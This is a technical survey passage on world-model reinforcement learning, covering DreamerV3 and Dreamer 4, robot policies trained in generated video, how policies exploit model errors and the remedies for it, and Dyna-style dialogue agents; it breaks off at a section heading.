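*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) introduced DreamerV3, and *Nature* published a version in 2025. The first Dreamer handled only continuous control, and the second surpassed human performance on Atari. DreamerV3 was meant to learn very different tasks with the same settings.

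Its latent state has two parts. The recurrent state h is a memory that the network updates at every step. The code z describes the current moment as a list of discrete choices, each with 64 options in the standard model of 200 million parameters. For each real step, the model does the following:

1. The sequence model computes the new h from the previous h, the previous z and the last action.
2. The dynamics predictor estimates the probabilities of the new z from h alone, without the new image.
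3. The encoder looks at the new image as well as h and produces the actual z.
4. Separate output networks, or heads, use h and z to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. A decoder uses them to reconstruct the image.

The codes are stochastic, meaning the model samples them from its predicted probabilities. Each sample contains one definite outcome, so the codes can represent either-or events that MBPO's bell curves could not.

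Three losses train the model. The prediction loss measures errors in predicting the image, the reward and the end of the episode. The dynamics loss moves the predictor's probabilities in step 2 toward the encoder's in step 3. The representation loss moves the encoder's probabilities toward the predictor's, with a tenth of the weight, so that the encoder favors codes that are easy to predict. If this effect were too strong, the encoder would give every image the same code, which is perfectly predictable but carries no information about the image. To prevent that, the dynamics and representation losses switch off once the gap between the two sets of probabilities is small enough.

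DreamerV3 also avoids the imbalance that ruined MBPO's reward predictions. Its reward head outputs probabilities for fixed values called bins, and the predicted reward is the average of the bins weighted by those probabilities. With bins at 0 and 1, for instance, the training target for a reward of 0.3 would be a probability of 0.7 on the first and 0.3 on the second. The loss depends only on these probabilities, so the size of a reward does not determine the size of the update. The critic uses the same format. For vector observations such as joint velocities, DreamerV3 compresses large values with the symlog function, sign(x) ln(|x| + 1), which turns 1,000 into 6.9 and leaves 0.1 almost unchanged.

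Value-aware learning and MuZero suggest that a model need not reproduce its observations. Hafner and colleagues blocked DreamerV3's learning signals one at a time on 14 tasks. Blocking the image reconstruction signal hurt performance more than stopping reward and value predictions from shaping the latent state. One likely reason is that every frame provides a reconstruction target, whereas rewards can be rare. But reconstruction also makes the latent state carry visual detail that the policy does not need.

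### Learning from 15 imagined steps

Reinforcement learning on rollouts from a world model is called imagination training. DreamerV3 encodes a stored real sequence to get a starting h and z. The actor then chooses an action, the sequence model updates h, the dynamics predictor samples a new z, and the heads predict the reward and whether the episode continues. This repeats for 15 steps. The encoder has no new images to process during the rollout, and the decoder isn't needed.

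Fifteen steps are too few to reach most distant rewards, so the critic has to estimate what comes afterward. DreamerV3 combines its estimates with the predicted rewards in a λ-return, which it computes backward from the end of the rollout:

R_t = r_t + γ c_t [ (1 − λ) v′ + λ R_(t+1) ]

Here v′ is the critic's value for the next state, and c_t is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. The return at the final state is the critic's value there. When λ is 0, each target uses one reward and the next state's value, as in ordinary temporal-difference learning. When λ is 1, it uses all the predicted rewards and only the final state's value.

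The table gives a worked example of a three-step rollout with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.95. Only the third step has a reward, and the critic's value estimate for the final state is 2.

| Step from | Reward | Value of next state | λ-return |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₂ | 1 | 2 | 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.80 |
| s₁ | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 × (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 2.80) = 2.42 |
| s₀ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 × (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 2.42) = 2.09 |

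A one-step target for s₀ would be only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, because the critic's value for s₁ does not yet reflect the reward that follows. The λ-return passes that reward back to s₀ in a single update. If the critic values s₀ at 0.4, the λ-return exceeds that value by 1.69, which makes the action taken there more probable. The actor also receives a small bonus for keeping its actions random.

DreamerV3 sets γ to 0.997 and λ to 0.95. In a 15-step rollout, the last state's value therefore has a weight of about 47% in the first state's target, compared with 96% if λ were 1. An error in that last value affects the target less, but the target also depends on the critic's values for the states in between. Like the edge-of-reach states that Sims and colleagues described, the last imagined state gets no useful update within its own rollout. DreamerV3 partly reduces this problem by also training the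 critic on real sequences, with a weight of 0.3, and by continuing to visit new states in the environment.

### Where DreamerV3 departs from Dyna

DreamerV3 acts in the environment, stores what happens, trains its model on the stored data and trains its policy on the model's predictions. This is Sutton's Dyna loop, and Hafner and colleagues cite Dyna as a source. As in Sutton's mazes, the agent can discover optimistic errors in its model by acting on them.

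The main difference is that Sutton's agents applied the same update to real and simulated transitions, whereas DreamerV3's actor learns only from simulated ones. Accurate real rewards therefore do not directly offset false simulated ones in the actor's training. Like MBPO, DreamerV3 can simulate actions that the agent has never tried in a given situation.

Unlike in tabular Dyna, the state representation also changes during training. In a maze, each square keeps the same label, but DreamerV3's encoder changes as it learns, so the same image can have a different latent state later. The agent stores latent states in its replay buffer and replaces them with new ones whenever it replays a sequence.

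In Minecraft, DreamerV3 replays about 32 stored steps for each new one. It starts a 15-step rollout from each replayed step, which gives about 480 simulated steps per real step, similar to MBPO with one-step rollouts.

### What DreamerV3 had achieved by 2023

Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks in eight domains with the same learning settings. It outscored PPO, a widely used model-free method, in every domain. On the full Atari benchmark, it beat MuZero while using a fraction of the computation. In DMLab, a set of 3D mazes and puzzles, it scored higher after 100 million frames than the model-free agents IMPALA and R2D2+ did after a billion, although neither of those agents was designed to save data. On Atari-100k, it beat every method in the comparison except EfficientZero, which searches through its model at decision time.

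The best-known result came from Minecraft, where a player has to gather wood, make tools and dig deep underground to find a diamond. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes. The agent learned without human examples. It received a reward of 1 for each of 12 items on the way, from a log to the diamond, and small rewards or penalties for changes in health. All ten training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, while no run of PPO, Rainbow or IMPALA did.

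DreamerV3 found diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes at the end of training. The task was easier than ordinary Minecraft, since the agent could craft an item with one command and break blocks without holding down a key for a long time. An earlier agent, VPT, obtained diamonds using human recordings and 720 graphics processors running for nine days, while DreamerV3 used one processor for the same length of time.

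These results come from comparisons of complete agents. The main ablations remove individual losses and normalization methods, but none replaces the imagined rollouts with an equal number of updates on real data, as Holland and colleagues did for Atari. The results show that a Dyna-style agent can learn many kinds of tasks, but they don't show how much of its success comes from simulated experience.

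### Predicting tokens or denoising images

Other researchers kept imagination training and changed the model. IRIS, introduced in 2022, converts each frame into discrete tokens. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, then predicts the next frame's tokens one at a time. Transformers can use earlier parts of a long sequence directly, without compressing them into one recurrent memory. But *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) notes that producing several tokens for each image makes imagination slow.

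DIAMOND (2024) uses a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. This preserves small visual details that a compressed code might lose. According to *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, diffusion world models are weaker at long-term dependencies, such as remembering an object that left the screen some time ago. Repeated denoising also takes a lot of computation. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes one remedy, Horizon Imagination, which denoises several future observations in parallel.

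### The three training phases of Dreamer 4

Dreamer 4 combines a transformer with a fast form of diffusion. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) tested it on a harder version of the diamond task. The agent had to learn from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the game during training, and then play using ordinary mouse and keyboard controls.

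The first phase trains the world model. A tokenizer learns to compress video frames by reconstructing images with random patches missing. A second network, the dynamics model, then learns to predict the compressed frames from earlier frames and actions. The two networks have 2 billion parameters in total.

The second phase adds a policy and a reward head. The policy learns to imitate the recorded players on 20 tasks, such as mining iron, and the reward head learns to recognize when a task is complete. Both receive the name of the current task, but the part of the network that predicts the future does not. Otherwise the model might learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to find one, whatever the player does. The policy imitates stretches of play in which the player completed a task, but the video predictor trains on ordinary stretches, because training mostly on successes would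 make it predict success too often.

In the third phase, imagination training, rollouts start from recorded situations. The policy and a new value head learn from λ-returns while the transformer stays fixed. The policy update uses only the sign of each action's advantage, which is the λ-return minus the value head's estimate. An advantage of 0.01 therefore counts as much as one of 10, and tasks with large returns do not dominate.

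During this phase, the loss includes a penalty that grows as the new policy's action probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy of the imitation policy. If the recorded players almost never dig straight down in some situation, the new policy will learn to do so often only if digging has a consistent advantage in the model. The penalty keeps the policy near behavior that people showed, where the model has the most data, but it also limits how far the policy can improve on the players.

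### Fast video without drift

Imagination training needs many frames, and a conventional diffusion model generated them too slowly. With 64 denoising steps per frame, it produced 0.8 frames per second on one GPU, while Minecraft runs at 20. Using only 4 steps raised the speed to 9.1 frames per second but made the video much worse. Its Fréchet Video Distance, which measures how much generated video differs from real video, rose from 306 to 875.

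Dreamer 4's training method, shortcut forcing, makes large denoising steps accurate. The network receives the desired step size as an input and learns to make one large step land where two half-size steps would. This alone brought the distance back down to 329 at the same speed. The "forcing" part adds a different random amount of noise to each frame in a training clip, so the model learns to predict from imperfect past frames.

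To help limit drift during a rollout, Dreamer 4 adds slight noise to the past frames before it predicts the next one. The model therefore relies less on fine details that it may have generated wrongly. Talvitie's hallucinated replay uses the model's actual mistakes instead of artificial noise.

Many diffusion models learn to predict the direction from a noisy frame to the clean one, which can leave subtle errors that build up over a long video. Dreamer 4 instead predicts the clean frame itself. In the complete design, this change reduced the distance from 124 to 57 while the model ran at about 21 frames per second.

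Better-looking video does not guarantee that a model responds correctly to actions, so a person also tried to complete 16 Minecraft tasks inside several world models. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4 and 5 in the larger version of Oasis, an earlier model. When the player began to build a wall in Oasis, the model soon added structures that nobody had placed. Dreamer 4's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed without cause.

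Most of the training video can lack action labels. Hafner and colleagues trained one version on all 2,541 hours of video but included the mouse and keyboard actions for only 100 hours. On two measures of image accuracy, it achieved 85% and 100% of the improvement that came from having the actions for all the video. This matters for robots because videos of people and machines are far more plentiful than records of motor commands.

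### Diamonds without touching the game

Hafner and colleagues tested the agents in 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes each. Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%. The strongest outside comparison, a vision-language-action model (a policy that takes images and an instruction and outputs actions), made an iron pickaxe in 11%. It started from Google's Gemma 3, which had learned from far more data, and imitated the same recordings.

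Some of Dreamer 4's advantage comes from its pretrained video model, since imitation worked better with that model's representations than with Gemma 3's. Imagination training then improved on the imitation policy, most clearly for the hardest items, and the agent also reached them faster. Both policies used the same recordings and world model, so the improvement is direct evidence that training inside the model helped.

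The two diamond results come from different versions of the task.

| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | About 1,400 hours of its own play | 2,541 hours of human play |
| Image size | 64 × 64, plus an inventory list | 360 × 640 |
| Crafting | Single commands | Mouse movements in the game's menus |
| Episode length | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Episodes with a diamond | 0.4% | 0.7% |

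Dreamer 4 followed a fixed sequence of tasks during the test, such as getting wood before making tools, so it did not have to choose their order.

Dreamer 4 is Dyna-style in the broad sense, but it doesn't correct its model with new experience from the real game. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a wooden pickaxe can mine iron. A Dyna agent would try this in the real game, get no iron, and use the result to correct its model. Dreamer 4 would repeat the mistake throughout training, because it doesn't play the real game until training is over. The anchor makes such mistakes less likely but doesn't detect them. Hafner and colleagues list adding small amounts of corrective online data among the next steps.

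### Robots that practice in generated video

Learning offline is attractive in robotics because a person usually has to supervise each attempt and put the objects back afterward. In 2026 several groups took vision-language-action policies that had learned from demonstrations, trained them further in video models, and tested them on real robots.

*RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had the strongest real-robot results among these. A two-armed robot had to sort bricks from a moving conveyor belt, pack and zip a backpack, and close a box with folding flaps. The starting policy was π₀.₅, a leading pretrained robot policy. RECAP, a method that learns from recorded successes and failures, used the same offline data as RISE but no simulated experience. Each result covers 20 trials, so one trial is worth 5 percentage points.

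| | Brick sorting | Backpack packing | Box closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ with demonstrations | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| RECAP | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| RISE | 85% | 85% | 95% |

RISE scores an imagined task before it finishes. Starting from a recorded situation, the policy proposes a short sequence of actions, and the video model generates the camera views that would follow. A separate value model scores how close each view is to success. If the starting view scores 0.40 and the generated views average 0.46, the actions have an advantage of 0.06. The policy then trains to reproduce the actions with their advantage as an input label, so it can also learn from poor attempts. On the real robot, the policy receives the label for the highest advantage.

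To limit compounding error, RISE generates at most two such sequences in a row. The second sequence still matters, as longer rollouts did in Holland and colleagues' Atari experiments. In an ablation on brick sorting, adding only simulated actions raised success from 35% to 40%. Continuing from the simulated states as well raised it to 70%.

Longer training does not explain the result, because RECAP leveled off at 30% to 50% even with 50,000 extra training steps. RISE still depended on real data. In another ablation, success fell from 50% to 5% when the real share of the policy's training data dropped from 60% to 10%. RISE also started with more than 2,000 human demonstrations per task, so it reduced the need for robot practice more than the need for data overall. Training took days on many GPUs.

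*World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared policies trained in a video model with policies trained in a conventional software simulator, testing both on four tasks with a real robot arm. The video-trained policies succeeded in 58% to 78% of trials and averaged 67.5%. The simulator-trained policies averaged 45%, and the original policy averaged 28.5%. The simulator was better only for closing a drawer, even though its policies had practiced on digital copies of the test tasks, an advantage the video-trained policies lacked. The two methods also used different rewards, so the gap does not measure realism alone.

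### Starting in the middle of a task

Long tasks are harder because errors have more time to accumulate. In *WoVR+*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to pack a phone into a box, a four-stage task that takes about 700 control steps. When the video model generated the whole task from the beginning, objects drifted or vanished, and the model increasingly overestimated how often the later stages succeeded.

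Full rollouts also provide little practice at the end of the task. If a policy completes each of the first three stages 80% of the time, only about half of its rollouts reach the fourth. Zhou and colleagues instead used a video version of MBPO's branched rollouts, starting from recorded situations at the beginning of each stage and giving all four stages equal practice.

Search control still matters in a video model. The original policy packed the phone in 30% of trials. Training on full rollouts raised this to 50%, or 55% with a reward for each stage. Training on short rollouts started equally often from all four stages raised it to 75%. When short rollouts started from each stage only as often as full rollouts had reached it, success fell to 20%, mostly because the robot failed at the last stage.

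The same method raised average success on six shorter real-robot tasks from 39.2% to 55.8%. The world model learned from 120 robot attempts per task, and policy training used no more. To measure the saving in experience, Zhou and colleagues also ran tests with a software simulator as the real environment. In a bottle-handling task with random starting positions, the original policy succeeded 71% of the time. Training in the video model raised this to 92%, while direct reinforcement learning with the same amount of interaction left it at 69%. Direct learning reached 95% when it could use as much interaction as it needed.

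### Better models and new robot data

If simulated experience is responsible for these gains, training in a more accurate model should produce a better policy. Two studies each tested this by training the same initial policy in different world models. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compared WorldSync, a model trained to follow the robot's commands more closely, with the existing model Ctrl-World. On four real-robot tasks, final success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points higher with WorldSync. *GroundedDream* (2026) aligned a video model more closely with real physics. On four other tasks, average success after training in the aligned model was 12 points higher than after training in the unaligned one, and 20 points higher than before training in either model.

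Another way to improve the model is to restore Dyna's loop. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) runs the current policy on a real robot, retrains the video model on those attempts, and generates new attempts in the model. The policy then learns to imitate the successful attempts, both real and simulated, and the cycle repeats. The real failures were especially useful for retraining the model, because it had learned mostly from successful demonstrations and predicted success too often.

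The success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points over the original policy on tasks such as stacking blocks, opening books and scooping snacks. The simulated attempts accounted for 11.6 of those points, which suggests most of the improvement came from the new real experience.

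## How policies exploit model errors, and how new data corrects them

Errors such as the false successes in Guo and colleagues' video model do more damage than their average size suggests, because policy training favors actions whose results the model overestimates. Model exploitation occurs when a policy scores well in the model because of the model's errors but does worse in the real environment. This can happen even without the hallucinated values that Jafferjee and colleagues described, since an agent that found the exact best policy for its model would still exploit the model's errors.

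### Why optimization selects errors

Suppose an agent chooses one of ten actions, each of which earns a reward of 10. Its model predicts each reward with a normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The agent takes the action with the highest prediction, and that prediction averages 11.5. With 100 actions the highest prediction averages 12.5, and with 1,000 it averages 13.2. The model is equally accurate in all three cases, so the overestimate grows only because the agent searches through more options. Smith and Winkler called this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

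The agent loses nothing here because all the actions are equally good. It loses reward when the model is less accurate about worse actions. Suppose one familiar action earns 10, which the model predicts exactly, while ten unfamiliar actions each earn 8, which the model predicts with errors that have a standard deviation of 2. Each unfamiliar action has a 16% chance of looking better than the familiar one, but there is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten does, in which case the agent earns 8 instead of 10.

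Learned models tend to be least accurate where they have little data. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) point out in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* that the usual safeguards against overfitting do not solve this problem. Testing a model on held-out data measures its accuracy in states like those it trained on, but policy optimization steers the agent toward other states, where the model is wrong.

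### Why almost any error leaves an opening

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if there are two policies such that one earns more in the real environment and the other earns more in the model. The paper proves that if the agent can vary its action probabilities continuously, any model that scores two policies as equal when their real returns differ must also rank some other pair in the wrong order, unless every policy earns the same in the model.

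The proof uses small changes to a policy. If a change raises the real return but lowers the return in the model, the policies before and after it are a reversed pair. If no such change exists for any policy, the two returns always rise and fall together, and the model ranks all policies correctly.

This result does not show that exploitation will do much harm. The two policies may differ only slightly in return, and training may never reach either of them. The paper therefore also studies a relaxed definition that ignores small reversals, and derives a planning horizon within which larger reversals cannot occur.

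### A Doom game without fireballs

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an early case with neural networks. It uses a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute.

"World Models" (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a model to compress each frame into 64 numbers and predict both the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. It then trained a small controller entirely inside the model, using an evolutionary method that tries many variants and favors the ones that survive longest.

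In early experiments, the controller found movements that kept the monsters from firing at all in some simulated games. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could move in a way that made it vanish, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller's inputs included the model's internal memory, which made these movements easier to find.

One remedy is to make the model more random. The model gives a probability distribution over next frames, and a temperature setting controls how much the sampled frames vary. Raising the temperature makes the model's responses less predictable, so a policy that exploits one precise response succeeds less reliably.

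| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller beat the public leaderboard's best score of 820.

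The result at temperature 0.10 has a different cause from the fireball trick. The model almost never sampled the less likely outcome in which a monster fires, so no fireballs appeared whatever the player did. Every policy survived, so the controller didn't have to find an error to exploit.

Raising the temperature adds randomness everywhere, including where the model is accurate, and too much randomness makes the simulated game too hard to learn. Ha and Schmidhuber compared temperatures by playing the real game, so finding the best one required real experience.

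### Training on several models at once

An ensemble adds variation mainly where its networks disagree. Kurutach and colleagues showed why this is useful by first using a single network as the model for a simulated swimming robot. In each round of policy training, the predicted return rose while the real return fell. Their method, ME-TRPO, uses several networks and repeats four steps:

1. Collect real transitions with the current policy and train all the networks on the data so far. The networks differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training batches.
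2. Simulate the policy, choosing one network at random for each step.
3. Update the policy with TRPO, a model-free method that limits how much each update can change the policy.
4. After every five updates, check how many networks predict a higher return than before. If the share is no longer above 70% and does not soon recover, go back to step 1.

With five networks, policy training continues only if at least four predict an improvement. An update that exploits an error in one network will usually fail this test, but one that exploits an error shared by most of the networks can still pass.

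ME-TRPO performed better as Kurutach and colleagues increased its ensemble from one network to 5, 10 and 20, most noticeably on the harder robots. It matched leading model-free methods with about a hundredth as much real data, although the tasks lasted only 100 or 200 steps.

Simulating with the average or median of the networks' predictions did not prevent overfitting. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, performance declined later in training, probably because an average acts as a single model with its own fixed errors, which the policy can learn to exploit. Choosing a network at random was the most reliable of the alternatives tested, and MBPO also does this.

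### Penalizing uncertainty when no new data can be had

An agent that learns offline has no chance to discover its model's errors by acting, so it has to avoid doubtful predictions in advance. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) does this by changing the reward used in MBPO's simulated experience:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example with ten unfamiliar actions, suppose λ is 1 and u is 2 for each unfamiliar action and 0 for the familiar one. An unfamiliar action then needs a predicted reward above 12 to be chosen, and the chance that at least one of the ten beats the familiar action falls from 82% to 21%. However, the agent would also usually reject an unfamiliar action whose true reward was 11.

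The formula comes from comparing a policy's return in the model with its real return. At each simulated step, the model may predict a next state that is worth more than the true one. The discounted sum of these differences in value is the model's total overestimate of the return. If the penalty λu is at least as large as the difference at every step, the penalized return can't exceed the real return, so training in the penalized model raises a lower bound on the real return.

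The λ that gives this guarantee can be too large to be useful. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, state values can be as high as 100, and the guarantee requires a λ of 99. An error of 0.01, on a scale that runs up to 2, then lowers the reward by 0.99, almost the largest reward available in one step. Yu and colleagues instead tune λ. For u, they use the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, which may underestimate the true error.

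Adding the penalty to MBPO raised its score on 11 of 12 datasets from the D4RL benchmark, and its average score from 23.5 to 36.7. To test whether the agent could go beyond its data, Yu and colleagues trained it to jump using recordings of HalfCheetah running. MOPO scored 4,017, compared with 2,971 for MBPO and 1,809 for the best recorded episode.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a cutoff instead of a gradual penalty. If the predictions of any two of its four networks differ by more than a threshold, the simulated episode moves to an extra state called HALT, where the agent receives −κ at every later step. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, these penalties have a discounted total of −100κ. A MOPO policy can pass through a region where the model is uncertain if the reward beyond it is large enough, but a MOReL policy can't reach that reward in simulation because the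 episode stays in HALT.

Kidambi and colleagues also trained policies in the same kind of model without HALT. These policies often performed about as well as those from the best model-free offline methods. But on three of the four robots, their real performance could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement, which suggests that longer training led to more exploitation. With HALT, learning was stable and the return in the model never rose far above the real return. MOReL averaged 64.4 on D4RL, compared with 36.6 for MOPO.

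These scores may reflect more than protection from model errors, because an uncertainty penalty may also lower the values of the edge-of-reach states that Sims and colleagues described.

Recent robotics work still uses penalties. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with PPO and reports results on real robots. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains robot policies in a video model and penalizes action sequences for which the generated video is badly wrong.

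### Correcting an error by acting on it

Dyna's loop can also correct the errors a policy exploits, as long as the agent can still act in its environment. The policy leads the agent to situations where the model overestimates reward, and acting there produces the data needed to correct the model. This is how Sutton's agents learned that a path was blocked.

In the example with ten unfamiliar actions, suppose the agent can choose repeatedly and learns an action's true reward by trying it once. It takes the unfamiliar action with the highest prediction, receives 8 and corrects the prediction. On average, the model predicts that only 1.6 of the ten will beat the familiar action, so the agent soon returns to the familiar one without testing the rest. Underestimates can remain, as with the shortcut in Sutton's maze. If one unfamiliar action really earned 12 but the model predicted 9, the agent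 would never try it.

Some exploitation of model errors can be useful while the agent is still collecting data. Kurutach and colleagues tested a version of ME-TRPO that used the policy's real return, which would not normally be available, to decide when to stop each round of training. This did not give the best results because the rule was too cautious, so the agent explored too little and its model was poorly trained.

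*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) deliberately uses a policy's exploitation of model errors to improve the model, in a task where a humanoid robot learns to pick up a box. In the model, the policy could move a hand into a lifting pose and the box would jump into its grasp. In another rollout, the box slid toward a hand that was not touching it. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot and retrained the model on the resulting data. In the example rollouts shown afterward, the model no longer made these errors.

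Correcting the model once is rarely enough, because an improved policy reaches new states where the model has little data. *Rollback* (2026) therefore keeps retraining its world model on the policy's latest successes and failures. The model starts from expert demonstrations, which cover few of the ways a policy can fail. It might predict that a block stays upright when it would actually topple, and the method could then label a failed attempt as a success.

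### Grasps that succeeded only in the model

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) measures how much this kind of correction helps. Its system, RP1, searches for a sequence of actions at decision time, unlike a standard Dyna agent. But a neural network does the searching, and it learns from rollouts in a fixed world model, so it can exploit the model's errors just as a Dyna policy can.

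In one task, a simulated robot arm had to move a cube to a goal position using camera images. Sommer and Schilling examined the failures and found grasps that missed the cube, although the model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm. A better search could not fix this, because these plans succeeded in the model's predictions.

They ran the trained planners for 3,600 episodes, mixed the new data in equal parts with the original demonstrations, and retrained the world model and then the planner. They did this twice for each of two world models, LeWM and PLDM, and kept the round that did better on separate validation tasks.

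An arm that never moves already succeeds in 56% of the tasks, so the adjusted score in the table is the share of the remaining 44 percentage points that the planner gains. For example, PLDM's original success rate of 85.3% is 29.3 points above that baseline, which gives an adjusted score of 66.6%.

| World model | Success before | Success after | Adjusted score before | Adjusted score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
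| LeWM | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 84.8% |

The false grasps seen in LeWM became much less common after retraining, but PLDM had the larger gain. A second round of correction raised PLDM's validation success from 83.3% to 90.3% but made almost no difference for LeWM.

The experiment doesn't compare this with retraining on an equal amount of other new data, so some of the gain may come from more varied data in general. Sommer and Schilling also report that retraining reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it, and that they cannot yet predict when exploitation will return.

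### Training a new policy in the final model

When an agent acts on its model's errors, the new data corrects only the errors that its own policies encounter. A model can therefore work well for the policy that trained alongside it and badly for a new one. The difference can be large, as Lu and colleagues showed by freezing the final models of strong Atari agents and training new policies entirely inside them. The table gives average scores over 20 real games of Pong, where scores can range from −21 to 21.

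| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

DIAMOND's original policy won by an average of 19.7 points, while the new policy lost by an average of 9.6. To find the models' errors, Lu and colleagues ran each model with a separate policy trained in real Pong. Balls and paddles disappeared, a ball reversed direction for no reason, and STORM's model did not respond properly to actions. The simulated games had looked consistent when the agents' original policies played them.

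The low scores do not show how much of the failure was exploitation. If the new policies exploited the models' errors, they must also have scored well inside the models. A model that responds badly to actions may instead give a policy nothing useful to learn.

The new policies also did worse in most of the 26 games in the wider Atari test, but the size of the drop varied. TWISTER's score fell from 97.8 to −0.7 in Boxing, but only from 87,665 to 81,410 in Crazy Climber. Simulus's new policy beat the original in three games. Lu and colleagues left DIAMOND out of this test because it would have taken about 17 days per game on one graphics card. Each agent had only one training run per game, so individual results could be due to chance, but the consistency across games and agents is stronger evidence.

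Lu and colleagues also froze models partway through training to test their idea that a model mainly provides variations on recent experience. The table gives the final Pong scores after 1.5 times the usual training.

| When the model was frozen | DreamerV3 | DIAMOND | TWISTER | Simulus | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
| At 50% of usual training | −19.0 | 16.2 | 19.2 | 20.5 | −7.2 |
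| At 75% | −21.0 | 14.5 | 7.4 | 18.2 | 11.6 |
| At 100% | −21.0 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 20.0 |

DreamerV3 supports this idea most clearly, but Simulus did better when its model was frozen than when it was not. Freezing the model earlier should also do more damage, because the policy then trains for longer on an uncorrected model. STORM's final scores fit this prediction, but the latest freeze hurt DIAMOND's scores most.

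Some of the models' errors may come from their training objective rather than a lack of new data, because the ball in Pong is small and adds little to the total image error. Lu and colleagues added a penalty for errors around the ball and trained new models on a fixed set of recorded games, with three runs of each. They then trained policies on the images these models generated. Compared with models trained without the penalty, average scores improved by 6 to 12 points for four of the five designs, while STORM's stayed at −21. DIAMOND's model gave the best average, −1.0.

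## Language models as simulated training environments

An agent that practices on live websites can buy the wrong item or delete a record, and often cannot undo the mistake. Practice on live sites is also slow, and many sites change between visits. Researchers therefore train such agents on text from a model that predicts how a website, software tool or person would respond. They tried this in 2018, before today's large language models, with an agent that booked movie tickets.

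### A simulated customer

*Deep Dyna-Q* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2018) gave a ticket-booking agent a model of its customers. The model is a small neural network that takes the conversation state and the agent's last message and predicts the customer's reply, the reward and whether the conversation ends. The reply is a label, such as a request for a theater, rather than free text. The reward is 80 for a correct booking, −40 for a failed one and −1 for each turn.

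After each real conversation, the agent trains a deep Q-network on its real data and refines its model of the customer. It then holds K simulated conversations with that model and trains the Q-network on those too. This is Sutton's Dyna-Q with neural networks in place of tables.

Planning greatly reduced the number of real conversations the agent needed. After 100 real conversations with human customers, an agent that also held 10 simulated conversations for each real one booked correctly 56% of the time, while an agent without planning never did. After 150, the rates were 64% and 41%. Peng and colleagues averaged only two runs of each agent, but the gap is large.

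Early in training, even poor simulated conversations were useful. Later they tended to make a good agent worse, so Peng and colleagues reduced K partway through training. They also tested freezing the customer model after its initial training on 280 recorded conversations, using an existing simulation program in place of human customers. After 300 rounds, the agent's success rate was 78% when the customer model kept learning and 64% when it was frozen. An agent without planning reached 65%, so by then freezing the model had removed the benefit of planning.

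*Discriminative Deep Dyna-Q* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2018) measured the damage without reducing the amount of planning. Its agents collected nine times as much simulated experience as real. The paper also added a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real conversations from simulated ones. The agent kept a simulated conversation only if the discriminator gave it a 45% to 55% chance of being real. The table shows success rates.

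| | After 100 rounds | After 200 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planning | 45% | 70% | 79% |
| Planning, frozen customer model | 35% | 24% | 0% |
| Planning, customer model keeps learning | 57% | 55% | 48% |
| The same, with the discriminator | 63% | 70% | 67% |

With a frozen model, the agent eventually failed to book any tickets in the tests. The filter prevented much of the damage, but the agent still finished behind an agent that did no planning. It is also unclear why the filter helped, because a version with an untrained discriminator scored higher at all three points (71%, 84% and 74%). Each figure comes from only 150 test conversations.

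### One simulated step in an online shop

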